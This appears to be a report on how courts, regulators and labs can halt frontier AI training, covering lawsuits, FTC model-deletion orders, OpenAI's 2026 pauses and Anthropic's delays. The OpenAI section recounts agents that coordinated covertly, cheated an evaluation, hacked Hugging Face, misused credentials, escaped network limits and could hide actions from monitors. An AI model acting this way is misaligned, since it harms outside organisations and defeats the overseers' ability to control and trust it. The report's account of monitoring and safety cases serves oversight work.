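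The two rulings conflict less than they seem to. Section 4713 refers to manipulation by "any person", so the government does not have to show that the supplier is an adversary, and the majority said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions. Katsas also made the reasonable point that a model that refuses an order in an emergency is a problem for an army whatever its maker intended, and that tests before deployment cannot reveal every refusal. But Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson's dissent is more persuasive. ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026) reports that she did not think the law covered "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions". A buyer who dislikes a written term can go elsewhere, and does not need a power intended for hidden dangers.

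Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on October 13 to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Varona, 2026, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The government opposed the request on November 18, and the petition was still pending two days later. *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) predicted that the full court would probably grant it, because the court had reversed pro-government rulings in three major cases since 2018. Lin's permanent injunction blocks the section 3252 designation, but the section 4713 designation remains in force. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* advises military contractors to treat the section 4713 designation as binding.

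Losing the Pentagon as a customer did not stop Anthropic's training. The company told Lin that the full set of measures could reduce its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars", and more than a hundred business customers contacted it with concerns about the dispute. Yet it released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June, while the section 4713 designation was in force. On November 19 it listed on Nasdaq and raised $81.3 billion, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*. Lost sales slow a lab's training only if the lab cannot raise the money elsewhere, and Anthropic clearly could.

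The case also shows roughly how fast a court can act. Lin issued the preliminary injunction 17 days after the suit was filed, then delayed its effect by a week. The export-control suspension of Fable 5 ended in less time than that, without a court ruling. Judges can therefore end a long government-ordered stop, but a short one may be over before they rule.

### When a judge will order a halt

An injunction is a court order to do something or to stop doing it. A preliminary injunction applies while the case is in progress, and a permanent one comes with the final judgment. The Supreme Court set out the usual test for the first kind in *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (2008). The plaintiff must show that:

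- it is likely to win the case;
- it is likely to suffer irreparable harm without the order;
- the balance of hardship favours it; and
- the order is in the public interest.

In *Winter*, environmental groups wanted to restrict the Navy's use of sonar off southern California because it could injure whales. The appeals court had ruled that a possibility of irreparable harm was enough for a preliminary injunction. The Supreme Court ruled that the harm must be likely, and that even if it was, the Navy's need to train its crews outweighed the harm to the whales.

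The test for a permanent injunction comes from *eBay v. MercExchange* (2006). The plaintiff has already won by this stage, so it no longer has to show that it is likely to succeed. It must show that it has suffered irreparable injury, that remedies such as money are inadequate, that the balance of hardships favours an order, and that an order would not harm the public interest. A jury had found that eBay infringed MercExchange's patent on a way of selling goods online. The appeals court treated an injunction as the normal result of such a finding, but the Supreme Court rejected that rule. The trial judge then refused to order eBay to stop, partly because MercExchange had been willing to license its patents, which showed that money could compensate it.

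This is the main reason a commercial plaintiff will rarely halt a frontier lab. Money can compensate for most business losses, and a large lab can probably pay. Justice Kennedy added in *eBay* that damages may well be enough when the patented invention is only a small component of a product, because the threat of an injunction would give the patent's owner undue leverage in negotiation. His reasoning would apply even more strongly to one publisher's articles in a model trained on a large part of the internet.

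The security requirement is another obstacle. Under the federal rules, a private plaintiff who wins a preliminary injunction must normally post security to compensate the defendant if the order turns out to be wrong. Judges can set a low amount, particularly in public-interest cases. But if the order idled a frontier lab's data centres, the lab could credibly ask for billions of dollars in security.

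Anthropic had an easier task against the Pentagon. Courts treat the loss of a constitutional right as irreparable, and Lin applied the *eBay* test on that basis. The order put little burden on the government, which could still choose another supplier. According to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026), the D.C. Circuit also accepted that Anthropic would probably "suffer some irreparable harm", but gave more weight to the military's needs. The same reasoning could protect a lab from a private suit if the government said it needed the lab's next model for defence.

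### Musk v. OpenAI

Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and later started a rival lab, sued OpenAI in a California state court in February 2024, alleging that it had abandoned its founding promise to develop AGI for the public benefit. Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's technology excluded AGI, and Musk asked the court to declare that GPT-4 was AGI and therefore outside the licence. If the judge had agreed, Microsoft might have lost its rights to GPT-4, but OpenAI could still have trained a successor. Musk dropped the suit in June 2024 and filed another in federal court in August.

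In November 2024 Musk asked for a preliminary injunction to stop OpenAI from converting its business into a for-profit company and to stop it from discouraging its investors from funding competitors. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers refused in March 2025. She considered it a toss-up whether Musk's donations had created a charitable trust that OpenAI was breaking, which was not enough to satisfy the first part of the *Winter* test. But she accepted that the harm would be irreparable if a charity's money were paying for an unlawful conversion, and she offered an early trial on that part of the case.

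OpenAI completed a restructuring in October 2025, and its non-profit parent kept control. At the trial in spring 2026, Musk wanted the court to undo the restructuring, remove Sam Altman from the leadership, and transfer more than $100 billion to the non-profit. In May the jury found that he had sued too late. Its verdict was advisory, but Judge Gonzalez Rogers adopted it, and Musk said he would appeal.

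Even a complete victory for Musk would have affected training only indirectly. OpenAI needs outside capital to buy computing power, and investors might have withheld it until the company settled its ownership. That could have delayed the largest training runs by months. But the court would have decided who controls OpenAI and who profits from it, and a non-profit board could have continued training the same models.

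### Copyright suits

Copyright plaintiffs have a better legal tool. Section 502 of the Copyright Act lets courts issue injunctions against infringement, and section 503 lets them impound infringing copies during a case and order their destruction in a final judgment. When the New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023, it asked for the destruction of every GPT model and training set that contained its work. The best-known orders in that litigation have concerned evidence. In May 2025 a magistrate judge ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT conversations it would otherwise have deleted, and she later ended that duty for new conversations. OpenAI continued to train and release models throughout.

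A group of music publishers tried more directly to restrict training. They sued Anthropic for using song lyrics and asked for a preliminary injunction to keep their lyrics out of the training of future Claude models. Judge Eumi Lee denied the request in March 2025. The publishers said that unlicensed training weakened their position in negotiations with other AI companies, but she found no proof of irreparable harm, and money could compensate them for lost licence fees. She also objected that the request covered an undefined and growing catalogue of songs. Even if the publishers had won the injunction, Anthropic could have removed the lyrics it could identify and continued training.

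In June 2025, in a lawsuit brought by authors against Anthropic, Judge William Alsup held that training Claude on books was fair use, which copyright law permits without a licence. Anthropic had also downloaded millions of pirated books to build a permanent library, and he held that this was not fair use. The company settled for $1.5 billion, about $3,000 for each of roughly 480,000 works, and agreed to destroy the pirated files. The settlement did not require it to destroy or retrain any model.

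The settlement also suggests how money damages could force a halt without an injunction. The Copyright Act allows damages of up to $150,000 for each wilfully infringed work. For 480,000 works, that comes to $72 billion, which would probably have ruined Anthropic in 2025. A jury would have been very unlikely to award the maximum, and an appeal could have reduced the sum. Still, the risk led Anthropic to agree to a huge settlement within three months of Alsup's ruling. Anthropic has been less vulnerable to a claim of that size since its stock-market listing.

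A small company may not survive the litigation. Ross Intelligence, a legal research start-up that trained its search system on headnotes from Thomson Reuters' Westlaw service, closed in 2021 and blamed the cost of defending the suit. *3rd Circ. Won't Rehear Ross' Westlaw AI Copyright Appeal* (Moreno, 2026) reports that on December 2, 2026, the Third Circuit declined to reconsider its decision that Ross had infringed. Labs that train general models can argue that their case is different, because Ross was building a direct competitor to Westlaw. The ruling helps other plaintiffs argue that training can infringe, but a plaintiff who proves infringement must still meet the *eBay* test to get an injunction.

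### Suits over safety

Unlike the publishers, plaintiffs who fear physical harm should have little difficulty showing that the harm would be irreparable, because money cannot compensate the dead. Their harder task is to show that the harm is likely, that this defendant would cause it, and that they have standing to sue.

The closest example comes from outside the frontier labs. In December 2024, two families sued the chatbot company Character Technologies, and Google with it, over harm to their children. They asked a federal court in Texas to take the service offline until the company fixed its dangers. In January 2026, the companies agreed to settle that case and several others. Because the parents could point to particular children and conversations, their claim was much stronger than one based on a general fear of a future model. Their request also concerned a product already in use, so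 a judge could have granted it without stopping any training.

Anyone suing to stop a training run because it might cause a catastrophe would need standing. In federal court that means a concrete injury, actual or imminent, that the defendant's conduct causes and the court can remedy. The best precedent is a 2008 lawsuit in which Luis Sancho and Walter Wagner asked a federal court in Hawaii to stop work on the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, because they feared it would create a black hole that could destroy the Earth. They lost, and on appeal the Ninth Circuit held that a speculative fear of future harm did not give them standing.

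The plaintiff in a similar suit against a frontier lab would have better evidence. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, so a judge could not dismiss loss of control as pure speculation. Hugging Face would have standing to sue for the damage, and perhaps for an order to prevent another break-in. But a judge would be more likely to order OpenAI to isolate its test systems than to stop training, because an injunction should go no further than the harm requires. To get an order to stop training, the plaintiff would have to prove that no lesser safeguard would work. Experts disagree about that, and OpenAI would call some who think its safeguards are adequate.

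No suit filed in 2026 seems to have asked a US court to halt training at a frontier lab. Legion LegalTech sued to get a model back. A government would be a better plaintiff than a private citizen in a suit to halt training, because a statute can give it standing and relax the test for an injunction. State attorneys general are the most likely to bring such a suit.

### Orders to delete a model

A court or regulator could also act against a finished model because of the data used to train it. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, has required companies to delete models on this ground since 2019. Lawyers call this algorithmic disgorgement, after the older remedy that makes a wrongdoer give up its profits. The rationale is that a company that deleted only the data would keep most of what it gained by taking that data.

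The first such order was against Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that had harvested Facebook users' data through a personality quiz. The FTC told it to destroy the data and any algorithms derived from them. In 2021 the photo-storage company Everalbum agreed to delete face-recognition models built with users' photos. The FTC alleged that Everalbum had misled users about face recognition and kept their photos after they closed their accounts. WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, accepted a similar order in 2022 over a diet app that collected children's data without parental consent. In 2023 the pharmacy chain Rite Aid agreed to delete images and models from a face-recognition system that had falsely identified customers as shoplifters. It also agreed not to use such technology for security for five years.

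None of these companies fought the remedy at trial. Cambridge Analytica was bankrupt and did not answer the complaint, and the others settled. A frontier lab would contest it, and would probably begin with *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021), in which the Supreme Court held that the FTC's power to seek a "permanent injunction" in court did not let it recover money for past wrongs. The lab would argue that destroying a finished model is also a remedy for a past wrong. The FTC could reply that the company is still using what it took, so the wrong continues while the model is in service. The FTC's argument is the better one if the model depends heavily on the unlawful data, as Everalbum's did, but it is much weaker if that data made up a ten-thousandth of the training data.

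To have a model destroyed under section 503, copyright plaintiffs would have to show that it is an infringing copy, or an article used to make such copies. Two European courts disagreed about this within a week in November 2025. The High Court in London held that Stability AI's image generator was not an infringing copy, because its weights did not store the pictures used to train it. A Munich court held that OpenAI's models did contain copies of song lyrics, because the models could reproduce the lyrics almost word for word. An American judge who followed the Munich court could order the model destroyed, but would not have to. The judge would probably prefer filters that block the lyrics, since these protect the songwriter without taking the model away from its other users.

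Developers also have no reliable way to remove everything a frontier model learned from one set of documents, so strict compliance means retraining the model without them. The lab would keep its chips, its code and its researchers' knowledge, and could start the new run before it deleted the old model. If the judge allowed enough time, customers might hardly notice. An order that also covered every model trained on the old one's outputs would set the lab back much further, because labs use earlier models to prepare data for later ones. But it would be difficult to trace which models those were, and the case for destroying each one would weaken with every generation after the original.

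A long halt is even less likely because a lawsuit can outlast the model it targets. The New York Times sued when GPT-4 was OpenAI's best model, and the case was still far from trial when OpenAI removed GPT-4 from ChatGPT in April 2025. A plaintiff could ask the court to impound a current model at the start of a case, but judges generally require much the same showing as for a preliminary injunction. The FTC faces an easier standard because, by statute, it can seek a preliminary injunction without proving irreparable harm, but it may not want to do so against a leading American lab. In December 2025, the agency set aside its earlier order against Rytr, an AI writing service, saying the order burdened innovation.

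A court could therefore legally order a lab to delete a frontier model, most plausibly if the lab had knowingly built it on a large amount of stolen personal data. The lab would have to pay for retraining and would perhaps lose a few months of sales. The judge could not stop the next training run as well without finding that the lab was still using the unlawful data, and the lab could usually respond by removing it.

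## OpenAI's training pauses between July and October 2026

In 2026, OpenAI paused some of its most important training twice in three months, though no court or regulator seems to have ordered it to stop training that year. The first pause came after its AI agents attacked Hugging Face in July, and the second came after a model in training reached the internet on September 20. In August OpenAI also halted some work on a new model called Astra because of its hacking ability, and in late September it shelved the release of a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra.

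### The attack on Hugging Face

In May and June, OpenAI began RL training for several research models that it did not plan to release. It intended many of the agents in these runs to work alone and without internet access, but on May 12 they began leaving notes for one another in shared software, which they later used to reach the internet.

An internal team noticed some of this in late May. But the leaders who handled a security incident in early July did not know about the message board or see why it mattered, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Staff rebuilt the software, which erased the board, and restarted the company's hacking evaluations. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that OpenAI had missed or failed to act on several such warnings.

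The evaluation that led to the attack was ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which a model has to exploit flaws in software. Of these, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and some of those 198 may have no known solution. On July 8, agents that could not solve their tasks set up a new message board and began sharing ways to cheat. The 198 unsolved tasks made up 93% of those they discussed there. On July 11, agents broke into Hugging Face, looking for material that would help them pass. They ran code on dozens of its servers, took full control of at least one and obtained a limited amount of private data.

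Hugging Face stopped the intrusion and disclosed it on July 16. OpenAI's own monitoring did not raise an alarm until July 19. By then, the agents had also gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters. Staff connected the two events the next day, and OpenAI announced its role on July 21.

Two METR employees and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how to keep AI systems under control, then spent six days at OpenAI examining the agents' behaviour. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), which Greenblatt (2026) summarises, found that about 1,200 agents used the message board between July 7 and 13, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. In their written reasoning, the agents most often explained the attack as a way to learn how ExploitGym's automatic scorer worked so that they could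 trick it. Most of them already had correct answers, obtained by cheating, but wrongly expected the scorer to reject those answers. According to OpenAI, the effort did not improve their scores.

Most of the activity came from an internal research model about as large as GPT-5.6 Sol. Greenblatt estimates that Sol itself accounted for roughly 5%. Outsiders could not use the internal model and OpenAI never meant to sell it, so an order against its release or export, like the one Commerce sent Anthropic in June, would not have prevented the attack. Customers' versions of OpenAI's models were probably safer than the ones tested, because OpenAI had run the evaluation without its product safeguards. OpenAI later found that the standard ChatGPT set-up can make a model more than 100 times less likely to attack the surrounding systems during ExploitGym.

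METR and Redwood did not check that figure. Their agreement with OpenAI let them examine only the agents' behaviour, reasoning and collaboration, not the company's safeguards or its plans for fixing them. They took no payment, and METR says OpenAI redacted almost nothing important to METR's conclusions. Their report is therefore good evidence of what the agents did, but it cannot show whether OpenAI's repairs worked.

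The problem looked larger as OpenAI reviewed more of its agents' past activity. On July 28, OpenAI (2026) reported a small number of cases in which its models had used exposed credentials on other services, including four accounts in the Hugging Face incident. By October 23, it had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). Most of those incidents were presumably minor, since Sam Altman said in late September that the Hugging Face attack was still the most severe the company had seen.

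### The summer pause in RL training

After the attack, OpenAI first stopped frontier models in its research clusters from running code or using tools that could reach the internet. It restored a more limited way of running code fairly quickly, then decided case by case which research could resume. It also deactivated and encrypted the research model behind most of the attack.

The pause was narrower than most headlines implied. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says the company stopped RL training for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. OpenAI did not report any halt to pretraining, and customers could still use its released models. AsiaOne's *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (2026), an Associated Press report, dates the start of the pause to July. OpenAI announced the pause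 on August 18, apparently after it had ended.

Smaller training runs then continued under stricter controls, while the largest planned RL run stayed on hold until August 28. OpenAI has called that run both "planned" and "restarted", so it is hard to say how much time the run lost. An OpenAI spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that the pause and the extra safety work had delayed Astra's release by "a certain number of weeks".

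Before restarting the largest run, OpenAI wanted stronger isolation for its research systems, wider monitoring, and more evidence from smaller runs that its models behaved as intended. It began to require monitoring for all RL training and evaluations in which a model at least as capable as Sol uses tools. Small classifiers first examine the model's internal activity, and suspicious cases go to automated investigators that need more computing power. OpenAI estimates that this adds roughly 20% to the cost of running the monitored models. If staff cannot establish within 30 minutes that one of the most serious alerts is a false alarm, they must pause the run or evaluation (Forlini, 2026).

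OpenAI itself judged when it had met these conditions. It briefed its board's Safety and Security Committee on the new controls. The security requirements were fairly concrete, but the company published no measurable standard for how much evidence of good behaviour would be enough. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether OpenAI restarted the run because the evidence had reached a fixed level or because the managers felt they had waited long enough.

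### Astra and the Critical threshold

The halt to Astra work had a different cause. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy on dangerous capabilities, sets thresholds at which a model needs stronger safeguards. A model reaches the Critical level in cybersecurity if, without a person guiding each step, it can either find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected real-world systems, or plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target given only a general goal.

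On August 7, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) said the company could not rule out that Astra had reached this level. Astra had played no part in the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI paused only the internal work with Astra that did not yet meet its new security requirements, such as restricted network access and better protection for the model's weights. Eleven days later, OpenAI still had a significant number of tasks to move to more secure systems, and it was moving safety and alignment research first.

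OpenAI could end this pause one task at a time. A team could resume its work with Astra once the team's systems met the requirements, even if Astra remained just as capable of hacking. The Critical threshold therefore required better security during development, but OpenAI did not treat it as a limit on how capable Astra could become.

On September 1, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the designation, the company's first at the Critical level for any model. Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can write working attacks for known flaws. OpenAI worried that Astra might have seen some of those flaws in training, so it built another test from 20 recent ones. Astra did far better than Sol on that test too. In expert-led assessments, Astra also found unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and operating system and combined them into working attacks. These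 results are little evidence of how good Astra is at law or management, so they do not show that it was close to AGI in the broader senses.

In the same announcement, OpenAI said Astra's safeguards were good enough for release, with its most advanced hacking abilities available at first only to a small group of testers. The company was still holding back some smaller experimental training runs. OpenAI's strongest evidence that Astra would behave safely was a test modelled on the July attack. It gave each model very difficult or impossible hacking tasks and checked whether the model would try to attack the surrounding security systems instead. Sol tried in 56% of the tests, and Astra tried in none.

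That is a large improvement in the behaviour that had caused the trouble. But OpenAI designed and ran the test itself, and the agents in July had reasoned at length about how their evaluation worked. A model that recognises a test may behave better in it than in ordinary use, so the result is weaker evidence than it appears.

### The second pause

On September 20, an agent in an OpenAI training run was searching a stored copy of the web for an obscure piece of information. It was not supposed to have access to the live internet. When its searches failed, the agent found a gap in OpenAI's network restrictions and used it to send questions to an outside chatbot. After checking that the chatbot was answering, it sent 18 more questions, four of which asked for ways to reach more of the internet. NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents* dates this to September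 2, but OpenAI's report gives September 20.

The agent did no reported damage, but OpenAI was worried about how its controls had performed. An alert reached a human reviewer, but the run did not stop automatically as it should have, and staff were confused about whether to stop it. They stopped it by hand about two and a half hours after the reviewer acknowledged the alert, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). OpenAI had announced its 30-minute rule a month earlier. Either the rule did not apply to an alert of this level or staff failed to follow it. Either way, OpenAI was less able to stop a run than its August announcement suggested.

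OpenAI then decided to pause "all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use (defined broadly)" for its most capable models. Inference means running a trained model. If "with tool-use" applies only to inference, OpenAI halted every kind of training on those models. If it applies to the whole list, pretraining could have continued, because a model in pretraining learns from stored data and uses no tools. The second reading fits better with OpenAI's October announcement, which mentioned the return of RL training and internal inference but not of pretraining. Customers seem to have kept access to released models throughout.

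The length of the pause is also uncertain. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that OpenAI resumed on October 1, 11 days after the pause began. That count starts on September 20, when OpenAI stopped the affected run. But OpenAI decided on the wider pause later, on September 25 according to the Associated Press. If that date is right, most of the affected work stopped for only about six days.

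The Associated Press also connected the decision to another disclosure, made a few hours earlier, that OpenAI was reviewing incidents from the summer in which its agents had gone beyond their instructions on US government websites. At the Department of Education, agents had found keys that gave access to government data, though they collected only public information. In a case involving the Securities and Exchange Commission, agents had reposted public information elsewhere on the internet. This disclosure may have influenced the timing, but OpenAI's report gives the September 20 incident as the reason for the pause, and OpenAI's conditions for resuming training relate to that incident.

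OpenAI would resume training only after it had confirmed that the gap was closed and had red-teamed its own systems, attacking them to search for other gaps. It decided not to resume training the model that had reached the internet, even though the training process had correctly penalised that behaviour. Abandoning that run was a bigger setback than the short pause, at least for this one model.

For the red-teaming, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to escape from its restricted research environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws that let them break out, move between systems and reach the live internet. OpenAI fixed the flaws before it restarted training. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* says the company used its strongest models for this work. Unless those models were already on sale, the pause on inference with tools must have had an exception for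 security testing.

According to The Tribune, OpenAI said the exercise found no easy way for agents to get online without its monitors noticing. This is only modestly reassuring, because a harder route may have existed, and in July the agents had spent days on the attack and combined several previously unknown flaws.

OpenAI published this account on October 23, three weeks after training resumed. The day before, METR and Redwood had reported on a pilot review they did earlier in the year of OpenAI's internal systems. They found several new weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had since patched every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes. So almost all the public evidence that OpenAI was ready to resume training comes from OpenAI.

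OpenAI also halted the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra during the September pause. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* dates this to September 28 and says that OpenAI's own researchers had raised safety concerns. OpenAI said it had to balance the model's capability against its unauthorised behaviour. Halting the release of a model it had already built would not by itself have stopped RL training or internal research. Before release, the model would presumably have to stay within its instructions more reliably, and OpenAI would again judge whether it did. On September 1 OpenAI had called the previous version of Astra its most aligned model to date, partly because it kept to its authorised scope. The same kind of problem appeared in the next version within a month, which suggests that progress on it does not automatically carry over from one model to another.

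### Safety cases before training

OpenAI has proposed that a safety case should come before a frontier RL run. A safety case is a written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular setting. Engineers have long used them for nuclear plants and railways. For an RL run, the main claim would be that the model cannot cause serious harm while it trains. The developer would support this with narrower claims, for instance that the model cannot reach the internet, that monitoring will detect it if it does, and that staff can stop the run in time. The developer would have to give evidence for each claim before training began.

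Someone can check each claim and see what depends on it, which they can't do with a general promise to be careful. If the evidence for one claim fails, the developer knows it has lost its reason for thinking the run safe. In principle, this gives the developer a reason to stop before anyone is harmed.

The September incident was a small test of the idea, because OpenAI already had a safety case that covered the model. It assumed that the model could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded. The first assumption was false, but the second seems to have held, since an alert reached a reviewer. The alert was of limited use, though, because the part of the system that should have stopped the run did not work. A good safety case would have included a tested claim about how quickly OpenAI could stop a run.

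The safety case did help after the incident. Because OpenAI had written down that its argument depended on keeping the model off the internet, it could see immediately that the same argument might fail for its other runs. That was a good reason to pause them all, and continuing would have been harder to defend.

The effectiveness of a safety case requirement also depends on who decides whether the case is good enough. If the lab approves its own safety case, a confident team can begin a run on a mistaken assumption, as OpenAI's did in September. An outside reviewer with the power to refuse would make the requirement much stronger, but would need detailed access to the lab's systems and enough time to test them. METR and Redwood had useful access in 2026, but no power to delay the October restart.

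### How voluntary the pauses were

The best evidence of what OpenAI would do without outside pressure is how it behaved before the public knew about the July attack. It was capable of stopping internal use on its own initiative, but did not do so consistently. Someone at the company saw agents getting unauthorised internet access in late May, and in July OpenAI restarted its hacking evaluations only days after a security incident. Yet it had also paused internal access to another model, built for long tasks, after that model took actions its users had not wanted. On July 20, OpenAI described how it had brought the model back with new monitoring. In replays of the earlier cases, the monitoring caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and those it missed were all minor.

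After July 21, OpenAI had little choice but to stop some of its work. Its agents had broken into another company, and continuing the same evaluations unchanged would have risked further break-ins and serious legal trouble. But OpenAI chose how much to stop and for how long. The attack came from an evaluation of a model it never meant to release, and it also paused training on models planned for release. That is some evidence of real caution, though the agents had first learned to use message boards during training, so pausing only evaluations would have missed part of the problem.

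The August halt to Astra work looks more voluntary. OpenAI acted on its own test results, before anyone outside the company had reported a problem with the model. A White House official told Axios (*OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026) that the company had "voluntarily informed the administration" of its plan to delay the release. The administration had an interest in describing the decision that way, and OpenAI knew what had happened to Anthropic in June. But a threat against releasing a dangerous model would not explain why OpenAI also stopped internal work on it.

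In September, Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry into OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack, and an Australian hearing added to the scrutiny. Hawley acted after OpenAI had restarted its largest run, so his inquiry cannot explain the summer pause, though it may have made OpenAI more cautious when the next incident came. An inquiry can embarrass a company and produce evidence for a new law, but a senator cannot use one to order a halt to training. On September 30, an FTC official confirmed to Reuters that the agency was investigating several AI companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic. The FTC could ask a court for an order, but its inquiry covered the whole industry, and Axios reported that it had begun before OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack.

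In the week OpenAI announced its second pause, President Trump told reporters that the United States was not going to be "putting on brakes". OpenAI therefore had little reason to expect the White House to order it to stop training, and it would probably have faced no official penalty for a shorter pause. Altman had publicly called for a slowdown, so it would have been awkward for him to continue training after his own company's controls failed.

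The July and September stops are best described as pressured pauses, because each followed an incident and OpenAI was under growing scrutiny both times. The halt to Astra work was closer to a precautionary pause. In September, the failure of OpenAI's controls probably mattered more to the company than any threat from officials, since it had found the incident itself and the agent had harmed nobody. OpenAI said it expected to have to "hit pause" again as AI develops. It could still end a pause while under investigation, and it resumed training the day after the FTC official confirmed the agency's inquiry.

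## Anthropic's delayed training run and companies' own stopping rules

On November 30, 2026, Dario Amodei announced that Anthropic had moved the pretraining of its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. OpenAI had paused after its own controls failed, but Amodei said that neither an incident nor a credible concern about one had prompted Anthropic's delay. Anthropic wanted the time mainly to protect the model's weights from theft and to improve its alignment, or how well its behaviour matches what people intend. Global News' *Anthropic looks to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving itself, CEO says* reports that the company would wait longer if it was not satisfied with its progress by January.

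Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models until its classifiers get better at detecting misuse, and postponed the full internal deployment of one frontier model. Under a new rule, its researchers must wait 14 days after Anthropic trains a model that advances the frontier before using it in research meant to make later models more capable, though they may use it for safety work immediately. Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Amodei called this an experiment and a small first step towards a speed limit on recursive self-improvement. He wants Congress to set the wait at 60 to 90 days.

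Anthropic delayed only the planned pretraining run and continued its other research. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that dozens of technical staff, mostly from the teams that train and run models, had already moved to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and that more than 100 others were following. The company set up restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models and began replacing outside software with its own. It also found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. Amodei said that AI-driven searches were finding flaws on this scale across the industry, so the number is not evidence that Anthropic had been unusually careless.

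Anthropic had already slowed down once in 2026. In July it reviewed 141,000 evaluation runs and found that Claude had broken into three outside organisations. It paused some training, and product teams stopped developing new features while about 150 of their engineers worked on security, reliability and privacy. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reported that each team had to meet set security criteria before returning to its old work. The break-ins pressured Anthropic into pausing the training, but they only partly explain the staff moves, because Fortune (2026) reported that those began in April.

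### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic disclosed in its October 26 share prospectus, five weeks before Amodei's essay, that it had delayed pretraining a new frontier base model by more than a month to strengthen its protection against weight theft. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026) notes that Anthropic also warned there that safety measures might slow its progress against competitors and affect its revenue. Anthropic described a late start to training, although Hindustan Times' *Anthropic IPO filing reveals month-long AI training pause and security failures* (2026) called it a pause.

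The prospectus and the essay almost certainly describe the same delay, though the prospectus presents it as a risk to shareholders and the essay presents it as responsible conduct. More importantly, the stated reasons differ. Anthropic cited theft in the prospectus, and Amodei later added alignment. A company is liable to investors for a false statement in a prospectus almost regardless of its intentions, so the evidence that Anthropic delayed the run for security is fairly strong. The evidence that alignment was also a reason rests on Amodei's word.

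### How a company's policy could stop it

Several frontier labs have policies that are supposed to make them stop before anything goes wrong. Each policy sets capability thresholds and the safeguards a model needs once it crosses one. If the safeguards are not ready, the company must hold the model back.

Anthropic published the first of these, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. The policy borrowed its numbered safety levels from laboratories that handle dangerous germs. A model at level 2 might give some instructions for making a biological weapon, but no more reliably than a web search. A model at level 3 could significantly help someone with basic technical training to make one. According to NBC DFW's *Anthropic announces updates on security safeguards for its AI models*, by 2025 Anthropic had added thresholds for a model that could help a moderately resourced state programme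 develop chemical or biological weapons, and for one that could fully automate the work of an entry-level Anthropic researcher. The chief executive and an employee called the Responsible Scaling Officer decided whether a model had crossed a threshold and whether its safeguards were adequate.

The policy delayed a launch in February 2025. Anthropic was about to release Claude 3.7 Sonnet when its safety staff warned Amodei that the model might help someone make biological weapons. He was closing a funding round that valued the company at more than $61 billion, and competitors were preparing their own releases, but he told the staff to take the time they needed. After almost a week of tests, they concluded that the model was less capable than they had feared, and Anthropic released it slightly late. Infobae's *El dilema de Anthropic* (2025) relays this account from Bloomberg. The policy could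 therefore interrupt a launch under commercial pressure, but this case doesn't show what Anthropic would have done if the tests had confirmed the staff's fears and the safeguards had needed six months.

Anthropic has also changed its promises as its models came close to triggering them. In 2023 it promised to define level 4, including the warning signs it would test for, before it trained a level 3 model. When it released Claude Opus 4 under level 3 protections in May 2025, it had set only general thresholds for level 4. A spokesperson told Obsolete that the 2023 text was outdated and that an October 2024 revision had changed how the levels worked (*Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*).

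Version 3.0 of the policy, in force since February 24, 2026, removed Anthropic's pledge to stop training more capable models if it could not provide the required safeguards. Earlier versions had allowed exceptions to that pledge. The 2023 version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an extreme emergency caused by a reckless developer. From October 2024, Anthropic could also lower the required safeguards if another frontier developer passed a capability threshold without equivalent ones. Anthropic now commits to delay only while it has a significant lead over its competitors, and it may go ahead once the lead is gone, even if it has not shown that the risk of catastrophe is under control. In place of the old pledge, it publishes safety roadmaps and regular risk reports.

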